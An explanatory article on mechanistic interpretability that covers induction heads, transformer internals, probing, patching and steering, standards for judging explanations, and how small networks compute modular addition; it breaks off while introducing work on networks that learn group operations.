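# When mechanistic interpretability of neural networks is ready to explain behaviour

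## Mechanistic explanation and behavioural characterisation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the internal parts and steps that produce its behaviour. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters (or weights). Engineers start with random parameter values and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's answers. The trained network may translate text or write working code, but nobody designed the method it uses.

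Researchers usually study a neural network by giving it inputs and recording the outputs, as in benchmarks and safety tests. This produces a behavioural characterisation, which describes what the network does using only its inputs and outputs. A mechanistic explanation accounts for a behaviour by describing what the network's internal parts do and how they interact. Researchers disagree about whether, and when, a mechanistic explanation can replace a behavioural characterisation.

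### One behaviour, two descriptions

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a typical model will favour "sat on the mat" as the continuation. This example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic's study of this kind of copying.

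As a behaviour, copying is a regularity in a model's outputs. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model gives B a higher probability when A appears again. Researchers can establish this without examining the network's internals, for instance by repeating a sequence of random tokens that no model can have memorised. The outputs also show that copying improves some predictions and worsens others. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of Harry Potter before and after it learned to copy during training. The model got better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice before.

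This copying is done by two attention heads, parts of the network that move information from one position in the text to another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain it with the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. The previous-token head, in an early layer, writes into each position a record of the token just before it, so the position of C also records that B came before. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, the second B, with those records. The match is at C, so the head attends mostly to that position and raises the score of C as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the positions of the first B and C share no information until the first head copies from one to the other.

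Different mechanisms can produce the same copying behaviour, so the behaviour alone is not enough to identify the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, copies by another mechanism. In this one, the earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

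The term "induction head" isn't purely mechanistic either, since a researcher can apply it based on a head's behaviour without analysing its weights. In large models, where reading the mechanism off the weights was too hard, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also uses a behavioural measure, an induction score that averages the share of a head's attention going to that following token over 1,000 random sequences.

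Olsson and colleagues also proposed, more broadly, that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text grows longer. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Later work has narrowed the claim. Barez and colleagues report that few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt, comes to depend mainly on a different kind of head, the function-vector head, and that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training.

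### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

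The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which compute outputs from the stream and add them back into it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of every attention head and MLP up to that point. At the last position, the model converts the final stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can work out how much each part added directly to a given score.

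An attention head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position by the key at that position and at each earlier one, turns the products into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. In the copying example, the query at the second B encodes "B", the key at C encodes "preceded by B", and the value at C encodes "C". An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, then passes each number through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero) to get the outputs of its neurons. It multiplies these outputs by a second matrix to return to the stream's length.

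A network's parameters stay fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, change with every input. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, while internal methods also use parameters or activations. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still do not amount to an explanation. Running the model on a new prompt shows how it responds, but this is another behavioural test.

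### Features and circuits

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, which makes them hard to use as units of explanation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads have the same problem. Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or task that a network represents, often as a direction in its activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues require more than a correlation in their definition, so a feature must also change the model's behaviour when someone turns it up or down.

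A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network could represent each feature with one of these directions, with a little interference between them. Each neuron would then take part in many unrelated features, which fits what researchers observe but does not prove the hypothesis. In 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, polysemantic neurons arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. If superposition is right, researchers have to recover the features from the mixture. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few units from a large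 dictionary.

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, MLPs, neurons or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. For example, the previous-token head, the induction head and the connection between them form a circuit. A proposed circuit may cover a whole task, which researchers represent by a dataset of prompts, or only how the model arrived at one answer to one prompt.

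### Ablation, patching, probing and steering

Ablating part of a network means removing its contribution, for example by replacing its activation with zero or an average, to see what changes. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models. The models' task was to continue patterned sequences of random tokens. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The model with 3 billion did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads made little or no difference.

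A more precise form of ablation leaves the head in place and blocks only one pattern of attention. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports that blocking the induction pattern in 1% of the induction heads of Llama-3-8B hurt performance about as much as removing those heads. This links the performance loss to the copying pattern rather than to another function those heads might have.

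A drop in performance after ablating part of a network shows that the behaviour depends on that part, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't. A network may contain several groups of components that do the same thing, and researchers have also seen the remaining components take over the function of an ablated one, an effect called self-repair.

Activation patching tests what an activation causes by copying it from the model's run on one input into its run on another. For example, if the account of induction heads is right, copying the induction head's output at the last position from a run on A B D A B into a run on A B C A B should shift the prediction from C towards D. To measure the shift, the experimenter picks a score, such as the logit of C minus the logit of D, and subtracts its value in the patched run from its value in the original run. Ablation tests whether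 a part matters, and patching can also test which information the part carries.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 probe by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler that distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using the activations of layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Such a result shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the property. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that a model may output a falsehood even though its middle layers have separated true from false. Later layers could override the information or never use it, and the probe's result does not show which happened.

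Showing that a network uses information, and does not just contain it, requires an intervention, and Saanum and colleagues carried one out. In a text about both San Antonio and San Francisco, "San" has two possible successors, and the simple copying rule does not determine which to choose. Some induction heads in later layers nevertheless attend more to the right one. In artificial sequences with the same kind of ambiguity, probes on certain heads detected with over 90% accuracy whether the current stretch of the pattern matched the previous one. When the team ablated one of these heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right context.

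So the later head did depend on the earlier one. But the ablation removed everything the earlier head carried, not just the property the probe detected. Amnesic probing is a narrower test that deletes from the activation only the direction the probe found. Unchanged behaviour under this test would not prove that the information was unused, since the network might hold a second copy elsewhere.

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. Researchers often take the difference between the average activations on two kinds of prompts and add some multiple of it while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with requests that models refuse and requests that they answer, and could push models towards refusal or away from it. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but not whether other directions matter too. It also doesn't show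 that the model's ordinary refusals arise in the same way, because an added vector can act through pathways that the behaviour does not normally involve.

### Replacing behavioural study or supplementing it

Behavioural tests cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model could receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. A behavioural characterisation therefore records what the model did on the tested inputs and extrapolates to the rest. To replace it, a mechanistic explanation would have to let someone predict from the internals what the model will do, including on untested inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs".

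Supplementing behavioural tests is a weaker aim, which the same definition also allows because it counts knowledge that serves other practical goals, such as better control. The tests remain the main evidence about what the model does. Studying the internals may help researchers explain a failure found in testing, choose which inputs to try next, or distinguish two models that pass the same tests by different means.

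Olsson and colleagues came close to the stronger aim in one small case. They wrote that a trusted analysis of the weights lets one know how induction heads behave "without actually running them", much as a programmer recognises an algorithm in source code. They had worked this out in an earlier paper for a single head in a small model without MLPs, but could not yet do it for models with MLPs. An induction head raises the score of one token, but its contribution is only one of many terms in a sum, and the other terms also affect which token scores highest. A prediction about the model's output therefore has to account for all of them or show that they do not matter.

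Another experiment in the same study is closer to supplementing. Ordinary one-layer transformers gain little from longer context. The two-head mechanism explains this, because without an earlier head, the key at each position contains nothing about the token before it. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key blended in the key of the previous position. If their explanation was right, one layer should now be enough to benefit from longer context, and the experiment confirmed this. The idea for the experiment came from the mechanism, but the team got the result by measuring the new models' predictions.

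Barez and colleagues generally see mechanistic analysis, which takes a great deal of computing and research time, as a complement to behavioural evaluation "rather than a full replacement". But the cases where they call for it include confirming that a model lacks some capability and giving safety guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Behavioural tests cannot settle either question, since they can only show that a capability is present and only cover the inputs tested. The prediction would have to come from the model's internals themselves, which is again the stronger aim.

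Mechanistic explanation can replace behavioural testing for some of a model's behaviours and not others. For example, researchers might be able to predict from a model's internals how it copies repeated phrases, but still have to rely on tests to predict how it answers medical questions. Anyone who claims that an explanation can replace testing therefore has to name the model, the behaviour and the range of inputs. Naming the behaviour already takes some behavioural study, which some researchers argue should come first. Others have proposed standards that an explanation should meet before anyone relies on it.

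## What a mechanistic explanation must show before it can be relied on

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, argues that studies of a model's internals could serve as evaluations alongside benchmarks. To do so, their claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method keeps finding the same mechanism across runs and despite small disturbances. It is predictive if researchers can use it to work out what should happen under conditions they have not tried.

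Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and prediction, and none meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Concept bottleneck models, which are trained to route each answer through expert-labelled concepts, are falsifiable and maybe reproducible, but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model's heads give to each token, fail all three. Lee and colleagues give one-word judgements without a scoring procedure, and they do not rate circuit analysis by ablation and patching. A particular claim may also have much better or worse support than is usual for its method.

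### A neuron that could mean "doctor" or "male"

Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires a choice, and the model used the masculine "el". The reason may be that masculine is the default in Spanish, or that the model associates doctors with men. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that controls this choice, so that the model writes "el" whenever the neuron is active. Suppose also that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Then testing more sentences of the same kind or ablating the neuron again can't show whether it detects doctors or men, because both readings predict the same results.

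To separate the readings, the researcher has to change the distribution of inputs. If the neuron detects doctors, it should be active for a female doctor and inactive for a male nurse. If it detects men, it should be active for the nurse and inactive for the doctor. If it responds to both of them, or to neither, both readings are wrong. A neuron that selects "el" because of the person's profession is evidence of bias, while one that only passes on the person's gender is not. (Even then the model would not be in the clear. The stethoscope sentence states no gender, so an earlier part of the network must have supplied one.)

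Lee and colleagues conclude that falsifiability and reproducibility are minimum conditions. Both readings can meet them, and only their different predictions about changed inputs show which one justifies an intervention. The paper also counts holding up on unfamiliar inputs as part of reproducibility, so reproducibility and prediction overlap. Knowing which reading justifies an intervention would let a researcher detect a biased choice in a single translation, whereas outputs alone reveal bias only as a pattern across a whole test set.

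### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues want quantitative standards. They say that papers often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures, and skip comparisons with simple alternatives such as behavioural methods or random activations. Their framework has five dimensions. Many of its measures are based on an intervention effect, which is how much a behaviour's score drops when an experimenter ablates or patches the chosen components.

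| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores that a method gives to components match their causal effects? | Correlation across prompts between importance scores and intervention effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of prompts on which the intervention effect reaches a chosen minimum |
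| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between results from different random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost without them, performance kept with only them, and effects on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people understand and use the model? | Gain in people's accuracy when they predict the model's behaviour on new inputs |

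Some of these numbers can make an explanation look more complete than it is. Suppose the minimum effect is a tenth of the model's score, and the identified components contribute that much on every prompt. The completeness measure in the table would then be 100%, even though nine-tenths of the score would be unexplained. A reader therefore needs the size of the effect as well as the share of prompts. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

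The measure for human interpretability compares people who have the explanation with people who have none. Someone who had read twenty of the model's earlier answers might predict the next one as well as someone with the explanation. The protocol calls for baselines, but its examples (random directions, principal components, single neurons and supervised probes) all come from inside the network. To find out whether the explanation improves on behavioural testing, an evaluator would have to add a comparison with people who see only the model's earlier answers. Barez and colleagues warn that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that evaluating all five dimensions takes a lot of resources.

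### Why faithfulness has no single measure

An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that accepted measures of faithfulness can contradict one another. The paper studies a simpler kind of explanation than a circuit, one that states which parts of an input mattered for an output.

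In one example, a model gives a score of 20 to an input with four features. Removing each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. Three explanations each rate the importance of every feature, and the two features an explanation rates highest count as its reason for the output.

| Explanation | Importance of features 1–4 | Top two | Squared error in predicting the single-feature drops (lower is better) | Drop when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Drop when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
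|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on a different measure. A perfectly predicts how much the score drops when any single feature is removed, B identifies the pair of features that produces the highest score on its own, and C identifies the pair whose removal lowers the score most. The rankings differ because the features interact. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12 points, yet features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1.

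Shanklin and colleagues argue that the demand for faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation should claim, which comparisons test the claim, and how to combine the results. They think the explanation's purpose must settle these choices, so they don't treat one of the measures as right and the others as mistaken. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must state the main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove 4 points, more than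 correcting either listed reason. The even split may be a fair way to divide responsibility for the score, but it is a poor guide for an applicant looking for an error in the file.

Their proof covers explanations in terms of inputs. The same choice arises for circuits, since an experimenter can remove the circuit or remove everything else, and the two tests may give different results.

Researchers also disagree about what an explanation has to match. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated distribution of inputs. For instance, a program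 that looks up 7 × 8 in a table and one that adds eight sevens give the same answer, but a description of one is not explanatorily faithful to the other.

### Which explanations are mechanistic, and which are good

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. It must be model-level, explaining the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as tools and prompting strategies. It must be ontic, referring to real entities inside the model rather than convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be falsifiable. People mostly use systems built around models, however, so a model-level explanation may not be enough to predict what an agent with tools, or a group of agents, will do.

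Two rival explanations can both satisfy these conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) starts with two research teams that proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same algorithmic task. To help choose between rivals, the paper draws on the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One is accuracy, which is how well an explanation fits the data available when it was devised. Another is fruitfulness, which is how well it fits data that came later. Testing for fruitfulness is much like testing a machine-learning model on examples kept out of its training. In the strongest version of this test, researchers deliberately look for observations that might contradict the explanation.

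A further virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is being hard to vary. In the translation example, a researcher who believes that the neuron detects men might find it active for a female surgeon. The researcher could rescue the idea by adding "and also surgeons", then add another exception after the next surprise. Each patch improves the fit and makes the explanation more complicated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the trade-off as

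hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data given explanation E, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this value. The formula needs a measure of complexity, though, and the paper lists several: the number of entities involved, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, so simplicity has the same problem as faithfulness. The other virtues include unifying separate observations and appealing to general laws.

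### Finding the same explanation again

Two competent analysts may explain the same model differently because they chose different but defensible settings for the same tool. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested this with a circuit-finding tool on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale varied seven analytic choices, using only settings from published implementations, and converted each resulting circuit into a standardised statement. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2% of pairs of statements disagreed. Some of the disagreement was about circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. The circuits had a median overlap of 4%. The study covers only one small model and one task, though circuit researchers know that task unusually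 well.

A mechanism found in one model may not exist in another. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that researchers study particular models without an agreed account of which other models those represent. It is also unclear what would count as the same circuit in two models, since attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer. Trott proposes five ways in which components of two models may correspond: they may perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at similar depths, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight or activation space.

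Trott tried two of these on heads that attend to the previous token, the kind that induction heads depend on. He used Pythia, a family of open models, in four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size differing only in random seed. The heads emerged at about the same time across sizes and seeds, after roughly a thousand training steps or two billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. A researcher who has found such heads in one Pythia model can reasonably expect them in the others, but cannot assume that the same head will attend to the previous token. Trott identified the heads by their attention patterns alone and did not test their function, so even this result covers only one part of a mechanism. A researcher who only wants to explain one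 deployed model does not need any of this generalisation.

### Four criteria

The proposals overlap enough to yield four criteria for judging a particular explanation.

The first requirement is refutability, which means the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. This is stricter than the falsifiability required by Lee and colleagues and by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because a claim can be falsifiable without having been tested. The causal-validity tests of Barez and colleagues are one way to meet this requirement. A good test also separates the explanation from its obvious rivals, as the cases of the female doctor and the male nurse do.

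Reproducibility means that other researchers, making their own reasonable choices, arrive at the same explanation of the same model. It combines the second standard of Lee and colleagues with the stability dimension of Barez and colleagues, and Mahale's results show why it can't be assumed. Extending the explanation to other models is a separate claim that needs the kinds of evidence Trott describes.

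To meet the coverage criterion, researchers must state what share of the behaviour they have explained and over what range of inputs. Barez and colleagues include this under completeness, but Lee and colleagues have no separate standard for it. Coverage matters because, as Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. A circuit that accounts for average behaviour may miss a pathway active only on unusual prompts.

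To meet the last criterion, added prediction, an explanation must have led to a correct prediction that black-box methods had not already supplied. Lee and colleagues' predictive standard and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notion of fruitfulness both support requiring new predictions. The comparison with black-box methods is supported mainly by Barez and colleagues' complaint about missing baselines. Without that comparison, an explanation could pass by predicting only what a few more prompts would have shown, and there would be no reason to prefer it to black-box testing.

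An explanation can meet all four requirements even if people cannot understand it. A computer program could still use it to make correct predictions, although people would find the explanation harder to check.

### The standard rises with the claim

How much evidence these criteria require depends on the claim, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, assesses each claim separately instead of grading whole papers. To support a description of what a feature means, researchers must test it on examples they did not use to write it and show that it does not fit neighbouring features equally well. To support a claim that the feature predicts or controls behaviour, they need fair comparisons with other methods. A mechanistic claim must also be true of the computation in the unmodified model. Cautious wording does not reduce the evidence a claim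 needs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compared the wording of papers with the strength of their methods, and treated "may encode" as the same kind of claim as "encodes", only with less confidence in the classification.

The claim that needs the least evidence is about a single output. A researcher who says that the model wrote "el" in the stethoscope sentence because a certain neuron was active can test this by changing the neuron's activation on that sentence. The result doesn't support conclusions about other prompts, but the explanation can still help an engineer investigate a particular error.

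To claim that the model generally chooses gender by profession, the researcher has to show how often the mechanism operates across a stated range of sentences, including ones where the person's gender differs from the one usually associated with the profession. Other analysts should also find the mechanism. The explanation may leave some cases unexplained if the researcher reports how many, and the acceptable number depends on the use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while guarantees about a critical system may require a very precise one.

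The most demanding claim is that the model never chooses gender by profession. An explanation that covers 80% of a behaviour may be quite good as a general account, but it cannot support this claim, because the forbidden mechanism could be in the other 20%. Ablating the neuron and seeing the bias disappear from every test sentence is not enough either, since another pathway might produce it in other sentences. Zhao recommends stress tests with prompts designed to expose alternative mechanisms. These tests can find a hidden pathway but cannot prove that none exists. An argument from the model's internals could prove this if it covered every input in the stated range, which is most feasible when the network is small and has few possible inputs.

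## Modular addition: small networks that can be checked completely

Addition modulo a number n keeps only the remainder after division by n, as on a clock face, where 10 o'clock plus 5 hours gives 3. A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher can run it on every one and record its answer. This record describes the network's behaviour completely, so no account of the internals can predict its answers better. Researchers study such networks because they know exactly what needs explaining and can test a proposed mechanism on every input.

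### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of these pairs and worked out how it adds. The network places each number on several circles, at an angle proportional to the number, and adds the two numbers' angles on each circle. Going past a full turn has the same effect as taking the remainder. On the circle with frequency k, the angle increases by w = 2πk/113 from one number to the next.

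The method is easy to follow by hand modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 7 leaves 2. With k = 1, each step is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The network represents these angles by their cosines and sines, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The first gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the angle of 2. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.

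| Candidate answer c | Score on the circle with k = 1 | Score on the circle with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

In addition modulo 5, the nearest wrong answers on one circle score only 0.69 less than the correct answer. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on the other, so adding the scores from both circles puts every wrong answer 2.5 below the correct one. The extra circles matter much more modulo 113, because the nearest wrong answer on any single circle scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

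Their evidence came from the weights, the activations and ablations. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, showed only six non-negligible frequencies in the weights that turn numbers into vectors. Later parts of the network used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the ten matching directions, the team found that the neurons' activations contained the cosines and sines of w(a + b), as the identities require. These accounted for 93–98% of the variance in the activations along those directions.

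In the ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly raised the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the parts that an explanation leaves out usually hurts performance, so the drop in loss is unusually good evidence that this explanation left out nothing important. The explanation is less complete for individual neurons. A formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but less in the other 79.

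The explanation also revealed progress during training that did not show up in test scores. These networks "grok", meaning that they soon answer the training pairs perfectly but fail on other pairs until roughly 10,000 passes through the data, when their test accuracy rises sharply. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss of versions from earlier in training using only the five frequencies, and found that it began to fall well before the test loss did. The addition mechanism had formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. This only partly counts as added prediction, because the measure uses the frequencies of the finished network and the team had no rule for forecasting when the jump would come.

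An analyst's tools can also hide a simple mechanism. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the ordinary Fourier transform, which suits addition. Multiplying powers of a fixed base amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 2. A transform based on these exponents again shows a few clean frequencies. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the trigonometric method outside transformers too, in an image-generating network that adds numbers presented as pictures.

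### The Clock and the Pizza

A small change to the network can produce what looks like a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure above the Clock. It has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. When they replaced the learned attention with equal attention to every token, the network still reached perfect accuracy, but its internals fitted another procedure, which they called the Pizza.

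The Pizza averages the two points. In the example modulo 5, the points for 3 and 4 average to a point inside the circle at 252°. Doubling that angle gives 504°, which is 144° after a full turn, the angle of the answer, 2. The averages for 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to detect which line the average is on, and it can do this with absolute values instead of multiplication. The method works poorly when two numbers are opposite each other, because their average is the centre of the circle. On a 12-hour clock this happens for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, which have different answers.

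This weakness gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the procedures apart. The Clock predicts a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), while the Pizza multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are. When they isolated one circle at a time in the network with equal attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula 75%. But both procedures need numbers arranged in circles, and by a strict measure only 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy had such circles, as did 6–12% of networks with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of the other networks.

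Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not different algorithms. They took one network of each type published by Zhong and colleagues and, in each, analysed the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that averaging produces. Both also showed the dependence on the distance between a and b that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza. Across hundreds of further networks, the two designs gave nearly the same results. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

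The dispute is partly about what makes two algorithms the same. Zhong and colleagues relied on the logits and how they respond to changes in the inputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at what enters the first layer of neurons. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a network design whose points form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. They count this as the same algorithm because the torus can be flattened into the disc. Someone editing the network's weights might need to treat the two as different.

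*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks more abstractly, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem as a model. The theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. In the networks, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that the sets for different frequencies have in common. Because the sets are only approximate, the method works even when n is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

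This theory predicts that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, and the trained networks matched this prediction. In many settings, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the first-layer neurons with idealised waves and keep perfect accuracy. They do not know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why networks with more layers or learned embeddings use only a few frequencies when the simplest networks use about n/2.

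### Two accounts of networks that learn groups

Modular addition is a group operation, a rule for combining elements in which every step can be undone. Applying two reorderings of five objects in sequence is another group operation. There are 120 such reorderings, and researchers have offered two accounts of how small networks learn to combine them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that neurons sort reorderings into classes, such as those that move the first object to third place, and that the network narrows down the answer class by class.

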